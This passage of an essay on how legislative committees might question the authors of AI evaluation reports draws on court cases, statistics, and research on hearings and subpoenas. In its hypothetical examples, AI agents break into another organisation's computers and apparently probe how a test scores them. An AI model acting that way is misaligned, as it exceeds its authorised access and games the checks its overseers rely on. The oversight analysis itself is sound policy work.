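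The Supreme Court unanimously vacated the Arizona court's decision in June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona*, the Court held that if an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is using them as evidence of their truth. Calling the expert's opinion independent makes no difference. The Court did not decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial, because the parties had not developed the point, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024). If they were not testimonial, the Confrontation Clause would not exclude them, so the case did not ban every expert who relies on a colleague's notes.

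Committees often hear from stand-ins. An evaluator may well send its president to a hearing even though a researcher further down the organisation read and interpreted the logs. The president can usefully speak for the organisation, but may be in Razatos's position on the details. A member can find out by asking which parts of the work the witness did personally.

### Records that nobody wrote for a trial

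Courts usually accept business and public records without their authors. In Melendez-Diaz, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this is because people create these records to run an organisation, not for use at a trial. It contrasted them with a railway employee's accident report in Palmer v. Hoffman (1943). The railway company made such reports routinely, but the Court had refused to treat this one as a business record because its main use was in court.

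The same distinction helps in reading an AI evaluation. A developer's systems may generate logs automatically, before anyone knows there will be an inquiry. A summary that staff write for the evaluator after an incident is closer to the railwayman's report. Staff may write it in good faith, but they know who will read it, and an evaluator who relies on it should expect questions about that.

Court clerks have long had a narrow power to certify documents. A clerk could certify that a copy matched the record in his office, but not his own interpretation of what the record showed. Older state decisions even required the clerk to appear when his certificate reported that he had searched for a record and found none. How much a failed search proves depends on how hard someone looked. A report in which auditors state only that nothing came to their attention has the same weakness, and they are the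 obvious people to ask what they searched.

### Absent doctors in benefit hearings

Pedro Perales, a truck driver from San Antonio, said he had hurt his back lifting something at work in 1965. A surgeon operated and found no slipped disc. Perales's own doctor, Max Morales, thought he was totally and permanently disabled. Several specialists disagreed, and one, the orthopaedic surgeon John Langston, reported that Perales was exaggerating.

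At the hearing on Perales's claim for disability benefits, Morales, a doctor who had examined him, testified in person. The hearing examiner admitted written reports from specialists who had also examined Perales but did not testify, despite his lawyer's objection. The examiner also called a doctor who had never examined Perales to explain the medical evidence as a neutral adviser, and then rejected the claim. An appeals court held that hearsay alone could not defeat a claim when the claimant had objected to it and the only testifying doctor who had examined him contradicted it.

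In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that a doctor's written report could be "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, even with live testimony on the other side. The majority gave nine reasons. The doctors had examined Perales themselves, within their own specialties, and had set out their tests and findings. They had no stake in the outcome and had separately reached consistent results. Courts had accepted written medical reports before, sometimes even in full trials. Bringing doctors to more than 20,000 disability hearings a year would also have been very expensive, although the Court said this reason was not controlling.

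Perales had also never asked for the doctors to attend, although he had a right to request subpoenas, had a lawyer, and could see the reports beforehand. This counted heavily against him, but the same omission did not hurt Melendez-Diaz. The two cases are consistent because the burden of proof differed. The prosecution must bring its witnesses in a criminal trial, whereas a claimant in a benefit hearing has to show that he qualifies, and the agency is supposed to decide the claim without arguing a side.

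The majority added that nobody had attacked the doctors' honesty and that the dispute was simply a professional disagreement. That is true of the doctors, but Langston had attacked Perales's honesty in the report. Whether a patient is holding back on purpose is harder to describe in writing than an X-ray result, and it might have been worth asking Langston how he could tell. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought cross-examining doctors was essential in injury cases, and on this part of the evidence his argument is stronger than the majority's.

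When state agencies refused benefits and the claimant went on to a federal hearing, the claimant won 44.2 per cent of the time. The majority in the case took this as proof that hearings were fair. The figure also makes it hard to argue that the hearing was a formality, because nearly half of the refusals that reached a hearing were changed there. It does not show that written decisions were wrong 44 per cent of the time, since claimants with strong cases are more likely to persist, and claimants may bring new evidence to the hearing.

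Later decisions kept *Perales* from going too far:

- In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare*, the hearing judge had relied substantially on a doctor's report that the claimant had no opportunity to rebut. The court found fault with the procedure.
- A doctor who only reads other doctors' files is in a weaker position than one who examines the patient. According to Mass Legal Services' *Browne V. Richardson*, such a doctor's report could not support a refusal by itself, because it was "hearsay based on hearsay".
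- Courts have disagreed about how strong the right to summon a doctor is. In a brief, the U.S. Department of Justice described one appeals court as recognising an absolute right to a subpoena and another as recognising only a right to ask for one.

*Browne* is the closest of these to the situation of many AI evaluators. An evaluator who has mostly read what the company supplied, rather than running the tests, is like the doctor who worked from the file rather than examining the patient. A committee should give that evaluator's report less weight, or find out who did the original work.

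### Why welfare recipients got a hearing and George Eldridge did not

*Perales* was about questioning people who had written reports. Two related cases were about whether people could speak for themselves before the government stopped their benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to an oral hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that people on disability benefits were not.

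George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, he filled in a questionnaire for the state agency that monitored his condition. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, wrote to tell him that he no longer seemed disabled, and invited him to send more information. He wrote back disputing one point and saying that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped that summer. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he sued, relying on *Goldberg* to argue that the hearing had to come before his benefits stopped. Two lower courts agreed.

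The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by six votes to two. It held that what due process requires (the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure) depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the money and effort that the extra safeguard would take

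On the first factor, welfare recipients were living "on the very margin of subsistence", so even a temporary mistake could be disastrous. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and a disabled worker who lost them might have other income or could apply for welfare.

The second factor best explains when writing is good enough. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court gave its reasons why letters had failed in *Goldberg*. Many welfare recipients could not write well and could not afford help. In a letter, they also could not see which point was troubling the official and adjust their argument. Their cases often depended on whether someone was telling the truth, while Eldridge's depended mostly on medical evidence from doctors, who are used to writing reports. An X-ray or a laboratory result is also easier to convey on paper than aloud. The agency had told Eldridge its provisional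 view and its reasons, and let him see the file, so he could address the points that mattered.

On the third factor, the Court thought that a hearing for everyone who asked would cost too much for what it would add.

Judges can apply these factors and still disagree. The trial court had thought that Eldridge needed his benefits as much as a welfare recipient did, and that disability decisions could involve subjective judgements of conflicting evidence. *Perales* tends to support the second point. The factors are the right ones to consider, but they don't include a method for weighing one against another.

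### The three factors and an AI evaluator

Suppose a committee has an evaluator's report on an incident in which a company's AI agents broke into another organisation's computers, and is deciding whether to call the evaluator for questioning.

An audit report can affect more than one person's income. If it is too reassuring, the public may remain exposed to an unsafe system, and if it is too harsh, the company may lose customers over something that did not happen. A committee about to write a law based on the report has more reason to question its authors than one that wants background for a speech.

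The risk of a mistake varies between findings, so the committee should consider each one separately. A count of how many agents contacted a particular server, with the logs attached, is like an X-ray, and the authors could add little to it in person. A finding that the agents were trying to understand how the test scored them is closer to Langston's opinion of Perales. It depends on how the authors read the evidence and which other readings they rejected, and questioning can reveal both. Even on important points, calling the evaluator adds almost nothing if only the company's managers can answer.

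The burden of a hearing usually matters less for a committee, which is deciding about one report, than it did for the benefits agency, which had to consider a rule for every claimant in the country. A small evaluator may find the demand harder to meet if the people who did the work are busy with the next investigation. The third factor also covers substitute procedures, so the committee should compare a hearing with less burdensome options such as a staff briefing.

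Timing mattered in *Mathews* too. The Court accepted a hearing after the benefits stopped partly because the agency could pay the money back. By the same reasoning, a committee can safely send a company a stern letter on the basis of a report and question the authors later. It should probably question them before doing something it cannot easily undo, such as publicly naming an engineer as responsible.

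### Where the analogy fails

All these rules protect a particular person. The Confrontation Clause protects someone facing a criminal conviction, and due process protects someone whom the government may deprive of liberty or property. A committee that reads a report and holds a hearing usually isn't convicting anyone or taking away their liberty or property. In *Perales*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision on the "differing rules of fair play" for different kinds of proceeding. A committee's failure to call a witness is not normally grounds for overturning its conclusions.

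The court rules depend on a party who has a reason to question the author. Notice-and-demand laws work because the defendant has a strong reason to demand the analyst if the analysis looks doubtful. In *Perales*, too, the Court could leave it to the claimant to ask. Before a committee, a company that has received a favourable report has good reason not to ask for its authors, and the people whom the system might harm probably do not know that the report exists. The committee can therefore infer very little from their silence about whether the report is sound. It could partly make up for this by announcing that it intends to rely on a report without a hearing and letting any member, including those in the minority, require the authors to attend.

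A committee can also read the whole report, rely on the parts supported by good evidence and treat the rest as unproven until it has spoken to someone. A criminal court often lacks that option, because it has to either admit the certificate or keep it from the jury. The strict rule in *Melendez-Diaz* is therefore a poor model for a committee. The Court there refused to consider whether cross-examination would have been useful in the particular case, because the defendant was entitled to it regardless. A committee has no such right to enforce, so it should ask whether questioning would be useful.

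The analogy is stronger when the reader of the report has power over someone. A regulator that relies on an evaluator's report to fine a company or withdraw its licence may be taking away property, and the company can then argue that it should have been able to question the evaluator.

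## What live questioning adds and how well it works

Supporters of hearings claim that live questioning lets a committee follow up on answers, raise points the report's author did not foresee, find out how confident the author is, get commitments on the record, attract public attention and judge whether a witness is honest. A committee can get some of these benefits by letter. Others depend on how members use their time, which political scientists have studied in some detail.

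### An invented example: 20 runs without a success

Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI model failed in all 20 runs of a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended test network. A legislator might reasonably conclude that the model cannot do the task.

Twenty failures are weaker evidence than that. If the model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

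(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a model fails all 20 runs, the exact one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its true success rate is about 14 per cent, or one success in seven attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all 20 runs about 36 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who used it ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To get the upper bound below 1 per cent, the evaluator would need 299 runs without a success.

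The calculation allows only for luck. It assumes that the evaluator counted the right runs, set the model up well and tested the version that people will use. A questioner could check those assumptions:

| Follow-up question | How the answer could change the reading | Could a better report have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did you exclude any runs? | Perhaps the evaluator discarded a 21st run because the model had used a password left in the test files by mistake. Counting that run as a success raises the upper bound to about 21 per cent. | Yes, by listing every run and the reason for each exclusion |
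| Did the model try and fail, or did it refuse? | Refusals are evidence about the safeguards, and leave the model's ability untested. | Yes, by counting refusals separately |
| How much effort did you spend drawing out the capability? | A skilled team with better tools and a month to spare might get a success where an afternoon's work did not. | Mostly. The report could give the hours, tools and prompts, but whether more effort would have helped is a judgement |
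| Which version of the model did you test? | The company may have released a more capable version. | Yes, with a version name and date |
| What would you expect from a version released since then? | The authors may think that the result no longer holds. | No, if the release came after the report |

A better report would have answered most of these questions. Reporting standards such as STREAM are meant to get this kind of detail into reports, and a hearing is an inefficient way to find out how many runs a report omitted. Even a very careful report would not have answered the last question, but a committee could still ask it in a letter.

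### Follow-up questions and points nobody foresaw

Written questions work well when the questioner knows what to ask. For example, an evaluator asked to "list all excluded runs and the reason for each" will answer more accurately from the records than from memory.

Live questioning is better when the second question depends on the first answer. Suppose the evaluator says that the team excluded runs in which the software malfunctioned. A good questioner would ask who decided what counted as a malfunction, and whether they decided before or after seeing the results. If it was after, the questioner might ask whether anyone on the team objected. This exchange takes two minutes in conversation but perhaps two months by letter. A reluctant correspondent can also answer only the literal question each time.

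The advantage depends on the questioner noticing that an answer is incomplete. If a member does not know that evaluators sometimes exclude runs, they will move on to the next topic. In that case, a letter drafted by someone who did know would have worked better.

Authors also write for the readers they have in mind. A legislator with several hospitals in her district may want to know whether the test network resembled a hospital's, a question the authors never considered. She could ask it by letter, but a letter is less likely than live questioning to bring out something neither side had thought to raise, such as a passing remark that one of the researchers read the logs differently. We can only guess how often this happens, because researchers who study hearings have mostly counted and classified what people say without checking whether it was new.

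### How sure the author is

Reports often use terms like "unlikely" and "limited evidence", which readers interpret differently. A questioner can ask for something more definite. In the example, asking the evaluator how many successes they would expect in the next 100 runs would show whether they think the true rate is near zero or just did not have time for more runs.

Writing is probably the better medium for stating numerically how confident authors are in their findings. They can discuss the number for each main finding and keep the numbers consistent. A witness who has to give a number on camera may round it towards whatever sounds responsible, and listeners can mistake fluency for certainty. Live questioning helps mainly when an author will not commit. Pressing the author may then reveal a lack of information, as it did when Andrew Green told MPs that his team had not audited the HBOS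 report.

### Commitments on the record and public attention

An evaluator can promise to repeat a test, and a chief executive can promise to delay a release until the test is done. A signed letter with a date in it is a clearer commitment than a spoken answer, which the witness may later say referred to something else. A letter is also available sooner than an official transcript. Transcripts of US congressional hearings appear between two months and two years after the hearing, according to *C-QUERI*, a dataset of questions and answers from those hearings (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025). A committee that wants to hold someone to a promise should ask for it in writing the week of the hearing.

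A hearing puts pressure on a company to make the promise in the first place. A company can leave a question out of a long written reply and hope that nobody notices, but a chief executive who avoids it in person does so in front of everyone, and the next member can ask it again.

A letter can attract public attention, but less easily than a hearing. Journalists reported on both a Senate subcommittee's letter to OpenAI and the September 2026 hearing on AI agents. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park acknowledges that few voters watch hearings live, except on issues that the media cover intensively. Members share what they said through newsletters, press releases and social media, so the public sees much of a hearing in extracts that members have chosen. Those extracts are unlikely to include a careful exchange about excluded runs.

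Public hearings can penalize people as well as inform the public. Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) point out in *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight* that most government errors are neither crimes nor grounds for dismissal, so an uncomfortable public hearing may be the only penalty anyone faces. A letter is a much weaker penalty. But this is a reason to call the people responsible for the error, who usually aren't the people who wrote the report about it.

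### Can questioners tell who is lying?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a review by Bond and DePaulo (2006), suggests that demeanour is a poor guide to whether a witness is telling the truth, though people often say that they need to look a witness in the eye. Bond and DePaulo note that American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour when deciding whom to believe.

"Accuracy of Deception Judgments" combined 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying or telling the truth. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements, half of them lies. The judges did not know the speakers and had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements and 47 per cent of the lies. Of the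 292 groups that sorted statements into lies and truths, the best got 73 per cent right and the worst 31 per cent. The paper attributes the occasional high score mostly to chance.

Several of the detailed results bear on hearings:

- In 20 direct comparisons, people whose work should have given them practice, including police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than others.
- People who read a transcript did about as well as people who watched and heard the speaker. Those who saw the speaker without sound did worst.
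- Lies were slightly easier to detect when the speaker had no time to prepare.
- Judges who had some previous exposure to the speaker were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had none.
- Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying.

These results suggest that live questioning has a small advantage over letters, because a letter allows plenty of time to prepare. They also suggest that members gain almost nothing by being in the room, since they could judge a witness about as well from the transcript of a staff interview. The effect of wanting to be believed also means that junior researchers may look shifty at a televised hearing because they are terrified.

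Suppose a witness makes 100 statements and 10 of them are lies. If legislators judged them at the average rates in the review, they would identify about five of the lies and wrongly reject about 35 of the 90 true statements. Legislators may be more trusting than people in a laboratory who know they are supposed to look for lies. If so, they would wrongly reject fewer true statements but miss more lies.

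The experiments differ from oversight because the typical statement lasted 52 seconds and the judges had to decide immediately, with no documents and nobody else to ask. Bond and DePaulo regard this as a real limitation. They cite research in which people described how they had discovered lies in ordinary life, usually over days, weeks or months and with physical evidence or information from a third party. A committee can likewise ask an engineer when the first warning appeared, then compare the answer with the server logs and with what a colleague said in a separate interview. Live questioning helps because the two engineers have less opportunity to agree on an answer than they would if their employer's lawyers drafted both replies. The committee still catches the lie by checking the answers, which requires no skill at reading faces.

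### How members use their time

A hearing can deliver the other benefits only if members ask questions that produce them, and the usual complaint is that they make speeches instead. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, measured this using just over a million statements by members in 12,820 House committee hearings between 1997 and 2016.

Park defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Online workers read pairs of paragraphs from a sample of 3,000 and chose the one in each pair that was closer to grandstanding than to fact-finding. Park used their choices to score each paragraph, then trained a statistical model on these scores to rate everything else from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs not used in training, the model's scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers'.

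Members grandstanded more when they had less power to make law. The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when different parties held the House and the presidency, and about 1.3 points higher when one party held both. These effects are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4 points over time. Committee chairs' statements scored about 4 points lower than those of ordinary members. Scores were higher in hearings where many members spoke, which Park treats as a sign that the hearing was attracting attention. The average score rose very little over the 20 years, despite the common impression that hearings have become much worse.

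Park's scores compare statements with one another. They do not measure what share of a typical hearing is grandstanding, so they are not evidence that most of it is.

Members may have good electoral reasons to grandstand. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes another of Park's findings, that members' vote share tends to rise after a Congress in which they grandstanded more than before. *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to implement them. A hearing on an incident report is almost by definition about a problem, so a committee that wants technical answers might do better to call the same evaluator to a hearing on testing standards.

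Eldes and colleagues challenge the assumption that hostile questioning wastes time. They asked current and former congressional staff who organise oversight hearings to compare exchanges from two oversight committees between 2007 and 2010. The staff rated how far each exchange presented or sought facts and, separately, how confrontational it was. The two ratings had a small positive correlation, so members who were hard on a witness tended, if anything, to be slightly more factual. One exchange in the paper shows how a confrontational question can also produce facts. A congressman, furious that a 19-year-old had won a $300 million government contract, was plainly performing when he demanded to know whether anyone had been fired over it, but the committee learned from a witness that nobody had.

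Eldes and colleagues gave the same task to people without this experience, who rated confrontation and information as strongly opposed. This is a problem for Park's study, which relied on online workers and placed grandstanding and fact-finding at opposite ends of one scale. Some questions the workers marked as grandstanding may have looked useful to someone who knew the case. But the staff were rating attempts to bring out facts, and the Eldes study did not measure whether witnesses answered or whether the answers were already in a report.

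Party affiliation is only weakly related to how members word their questions. Rudra and colleagues trained software to predict a member's party from the text of a question, using 16,130 hearings of both chambers. It was right 59 per cent of the time, against a little over 50 per cent for always guessing the larger party. In some committees it did hardly better than chance, and in others it was right more than 70 per cent of the time. The choice of committee may therefore affect how useful it is to question a witness. The software could not measure the quality of questions, and many questions in hearings are accusations phrased as questions.

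### What witnesses tell Congress

How informative a hearing is also depends on who is answering. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. For House hearings from 1997 onwards, it also measures how much of each witness's testimony consisted of words associated with analysis rather than anecdote or personal experience.

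Government officials and researchers from universities and think tanks used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and representatives of religious organisations used the lowest. The gap was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, so the most analytical witnesses did not sound very different from the rest. Counting words is also a crude test, because an evaluator who repeats a report's executive summary would score well without telling the committee anything new.

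Committees invited more of the analytical witnesses when they were exploring a subject than when they already had a bill to promote, since by then they had less use for a witness who might complicate their case. In a separate paper on officials who testified between 1961 and 2018, Ban, Park and You (2022) found that divided government was the main influence on the information they gave.

Committees also need their own experts to make use of outside ones. In 1995, Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. Ban and colleagues found that the committees which had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. It seems that someone on the staff has to know the field well enough to choose the witness and prepare the questions. A summary of the researchers' later book, *How Congress Gathers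 Information* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), also links committees' internal resources to their ability to engage expert witnesses. A legislature that can't understand a written AI evaluation is therefore likely to struggle to question the people who wrote it.

### Short turns, coached witnesses and slips

House members usually have five minutes each to question a witness, including the witness's answers. An honest account of how an evaluator tried to draw out a model's capability might take three minutes, which leaves time for perhaps one follow-up before the next member starts on a different subject. Twenty members can question a witness for more than an hour and a half without any of them getting past a second question on any point. Few legislators have the training to improvise a better follow-up question about statistics or computer security.

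Witnesses prepare as well, and some of this preparation helps the committee, because a witness who has just reread the logs will give better answers. But companies can rehearse a chief executive to answer every difficult question with the same few safe sentences. A patient questioner can get past this by asking for details the witness hasn't rehearsed, but if the questioner has only five minutes, the witness can often keep talking until the time runs out.

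Witnesses who are trying to be helpful have the opposite problem, because a quick answer or a nod can undo a written sentence that took weeks to get right. Asked whether the model in the example is safe, the evaluator may say "yes, on that task, with the set-up we used", and a ten-second clip may include only the "yes". Complicated questions can also lead experienced people to misspeak. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, had to correct one of his answers to Congress on the same day.

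Committees can reduce this damage by inviting witnesses to correct or expand their answers in writing. A correction seldom reaches as many people as the mistake did, and witnesses might also use corrections to withdraw true but embarrassing statements. The committee should therefore publish both the original and the corrected answers.

### Letters, staff interviews and public hearings

Questions for the record, sent in writing after a hearing, avoid the slips and time limits of live testimony. They suit the factual questions in the 20-run example, such as the number of exclusions and the version tested. They work poorly when the questioner needs to react to an answer, and lawyers may remove anything informative from the reply. If the committee could have asked the same questions before the hearing, doing so would have freed hearing time for something else.

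An interview by expert staff keeps the main advantage of live questioning without the five-minute turns. Two staff members who understand AI testing could spend an afternoon on the example. They could open the list of runs with the evaluator, ask about each exclusion and see how the evaluator had set up the model. If the evaluator did not know something, they could agree on a written answer later. With no cameras, nobody would have much reason to make a speech, and the evaluator could admit to doubts without worrying about how a video clip might look.

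The case for private interviews is strong, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody seems to have questioned similar witnesses, some in private and others in public, and compared how many new facts came out. The research on grandstanding covers public hearings, so it cannot show that private interviews work better. Staff may also have partisan aims, and an evaluator who wants future work from the company may be no more candid in private.

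Defenders of public hearings can reply that interviews lack publicity, and voters learn nothing from an interview they never hear about. A company under investigation may find a private interview quite comfortable, and outsiders with relevant knowledge have no chance to notice a wrong answer. Members may also learn less, since they may not read a staff memo. Eldes and colleagues found that hearings with more confrontational exchanges were better attended. They suggest that members may prepare more for such hearings to avoid embarrassing themselves, and may also hear facts that their colleagues bring out.

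Publishing the interview transcript partly addresses this objection by letting outsiders check the answers, although few other people will read it. The committee can also hold the interview first and the hearing afterwards. Eldes and colleagues mention legislators who ask their questions in private and use the hearing to make the findings public, and they count this as a legitimate way to inform Congress.

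The need for publicity also differs between witnesses. The evaluator in the example has done nothing that calls for a public explanation, so the committee would lose little by questioning the evaluator in private and publishing the result. If the committee learned from that interview that the company had known about a successful run and released the model anyway, it would have good reason to question the chief executive about the decision in public.

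## Powers to compel attendance, and special counsels who offered their report as their testimony

When a witness declines an invitation, as OpenAI's chief executive did in September 2026, a committee may be able to order the person to attend, but it must then get useful answers from a reluctant witness. The best evidence on how well that works comes from three American special counsels, Robert Mueller, Robert Hur and Jack Smith, whom Congress questioned about reports they had already written.

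### Who can order a witness to attend

The US Constitution doesn't mention subpoenas, but the Supreme Court held in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927) that Congress needs the power to compel testimony to legislate. Todd Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee much the same in *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* (Garvey, 2021). House committee chairs can usually issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member.

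If the witness refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. A conviction for contempt of Congress carries between one and twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. The consequences of refusing also depend partly on who runs the Justice Department. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, served four months in jail in 2024 for ignoring a subpoena from the committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In November 2026, with Trump back in office, federal prosecutors renewed their attempt to have the conviction thrown out, according to Clough's *DOJ Says Bannon Trial Was Unfair In Push To Toss Conviction* (2026).

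Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but the Congressional Research Service warns that this may be inadequate against executive officials because a final ruling takes so long. In April 2019, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer and one of the main witnesses in Mueller's report. It interviewed him in June 2021, after Trump had left office, under a settlement that largely limited the questions to events in the published report. In theory, either chamber can have its own officers arrest a witness, a power called inherent contempt. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, a Congressional Research Service report, maintains that this power survives, subject to practical limits, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s.

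In Britain, most House of Commons select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". A committee summons a witness by vote, and an officer of the House can deliver the order by hand. The committee can't punish a refusal itself and must report it to the House, which last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. In 2018, Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation, even after the House ordered him to. The House admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser. A Commons committee later proposed making such refusals a crime.

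Under the Australian Senate's rules, committees invite witnesses first and summon them only if the circumstances warrant it. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets the Senate punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 5,000 Australian dollars (25,000 for a company). In 2024, a senator reminded the head of the supermarket chain Woolworths of the prison term when he kept avoiding a question about his company's profitability.

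None of these legislatures can do much about a foreigner who stays abroad. Their officers have no power to serve a summons or arrest anyone in another country, and a foreign government is unlikely to extradite someone for refusing to appear before a committee. When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to give evidence to the disinformation committee in 2018, its chairman could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered Britain. Rupert and James Murdoch, both American citizens, were in Britain when a committee summoned them over phone hacking in 2011, and they attended. A witness abroad can volunteer to give evidence by video, but may lack the legal protection of a witness in the committee room.

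### Whether a confidentiality agreement excuses a witness

A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena, because two parties can't contract out of a legal duty that one of them owes to Congress. Many agreements make an exception for disclosures required by law, often on condition that the witness warns the other party first. Congress even claims the right to decide whether to honor attorney-client privilege, which courts protect much more strongly than a contract.

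A witness who accepts an invitation has less protection than one who is subpoenaed, because a former employer or client could sue for breach of contract and argue that the witness chose to break the agreement. Even a weak lawsuit can ruin an individual or a small organisation. Committees sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to a witness who is willing to talk but wants legal protection. An AI evaluator bound by an agreement with a developer could ask for one, whatever the agreement's exact terms.

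The difference between voluntary and compelled evidence matters less in Britain and Australia. The Bill of Rights 1689 stops British courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 has a similar rule and also makes it an offence to penalise a witness for giving evidence. In 2018, Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, told a Commons committee about the confidentiality agreement she had signed twenty years earlier.

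Later that year, the committee that wanted Zuckerberg learned that Ted Kramer, an American software executive suing Facebook, was in London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The Commons sent an officer to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after officials warned him that he could face a fine or prison. The committee published many of them, though handing them over may have got Kramer into trouble at home. Witnesses in the United States can face a similar conflict when a judge's order or a secrecy law, rather than a contract, forbids them to answer.

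### The Attorney General's summary of Mueller's report

A special counsel is a prosecutor appointed from outside the Justice Department's normal hierarchy for a case in which the department may have a conflict of interest. When the investigation ends, the special counsel gives the Attorney General a confidential report explaining the decisions to prosecute or not. Unlike an audit report, it isn't written for legislators, and the Attorney General decides how much of it they see.

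The Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, in May 2017 to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election and any links between the Russian government and Trump's campaign. He delivered a 448-page report on 22 March 2019. Two days later, Attorney General William Barr sent Congress a four-page letter about its main conclusions.

Barr wrote that the investigation had not established a conspiracy between the Trump campaign and the Russian government. He also wrote that Mueller had reached no conclusion on whether Trump had obstructed justice, and quoted Mueller's remark that the report "does not exonerate" the president. Barr added that he and his deputy had found the evidence insufficient to establish a crime.

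Mueller objected in writing on 27 March that Barr's letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of his office's work and had left the public confused about critical aspects of the results. He asked Barr to release the report's introductions and executive summaries immediately. Barr preferred to publish everything together, and did so on 18 April, with redactions. Barr later testified that Mueller had told him by phone that the letter was not inaccurate and that his concern was the press coverage.

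For 25 days, Congress had a summary by someone who hadn't written the report, and did not know that the author had complained. On 9 April, Representative Charlie Crist asked Barr whether he knew what was behind press stories that members of Mueller's team were frustrated with the letter. Barr said he did not, though he suspected they wanted him to release more. The objection became public only at the end of April. Mueller could have settled the matter quickly, but nobody in Congress had asked him. In March 2020, a federal judge, Reggie Walton, compared Barr's statements with the report and criticised his "lack of candor". A legislature that has only somebody else's summary has a good reason to speak to the author straight away, even if the full text would satisfy it.

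### "The report is my testimony"

Mueller spoke in public for the first time on 29 May, in a short address published as *Special Counsel Robert S. Mueller III Makes Statement on Investigation* (Mueller, 2019). He said that his office had written the report carefully, that the work spoke for itself, and that he would add nothing to it if he had to testify. "The report is my testimony," he said, and he took no questions.

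Mueller did use his public statement to restate some of the report in plainer language. Bach noted in *5 Things Robert Mueller Said in His Public Statement* (2019) that several of his points concerned matters in dispute since Barr's letter. Mueller said that charging Trump had not been an option because Justice Department policy forbids charging a sitting president. He also thought it unfair to accuse someone of a crime when no court could decide the charge. But he said that if his team had been confident that the president clearly had not committed a crime, it would have said so.

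The House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees were not satisfied, and subpoenaed Mueller on 25 June. Their chairmen, Jerrold Nadler and Adam Schiff, argued that the public deserved to hear from him directly. Mueller asked the Justice Department for guidance, and it told him to keep his testimony within the published report. Nadler replied that Mueller did not need to obey because he had left the department, but Mueller intended to stay within the report anyway.

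### What the hearings of 24 July added

Mueller testified to the two committees on the same day. In his opening statement, Mueller (2019) told members that his team had "scrutinized every word" of the report and that he would not describe its results in a different way. He largely kept to this, though he answered a few questions more freely. When members read passages aloud and asked whether they were accurate, he answered "true" or "correct" or referred them back to the report.

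| Subject | What Mueller had written | What he said on 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Did the report exonerate Trump of obstruction? | It did not | It did not |
| Could prosecutors charge Trump after he left office? | A former president has no immunity | Yes |
| Trump's written answers to investigators | Inadequate, with more than 30 failures to recall | Agreed "generally" that they also showed he was not always truthful |
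| Trump's praise for WikiLeaks, which published emails that Russia had stolen | Quoted some of it, without comment | To call it problematic was "an understatement" |
| Russian interference after 2016 | Mostly outside the report's subject | The Russians were doing it "as we sit here" |
| Are "collusion" and "conspiracy" the same? | Largely synonymous | At first said no, then deferred to the report |

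The first two answers added nothing to the report but were easier to follow. The next three were judgements that Mueller had apparently not thought it his job to write down. They were useful, but none was a new fact about what Trump or his campaign had done. The last was a mistake that anyone could correct by checking the report.

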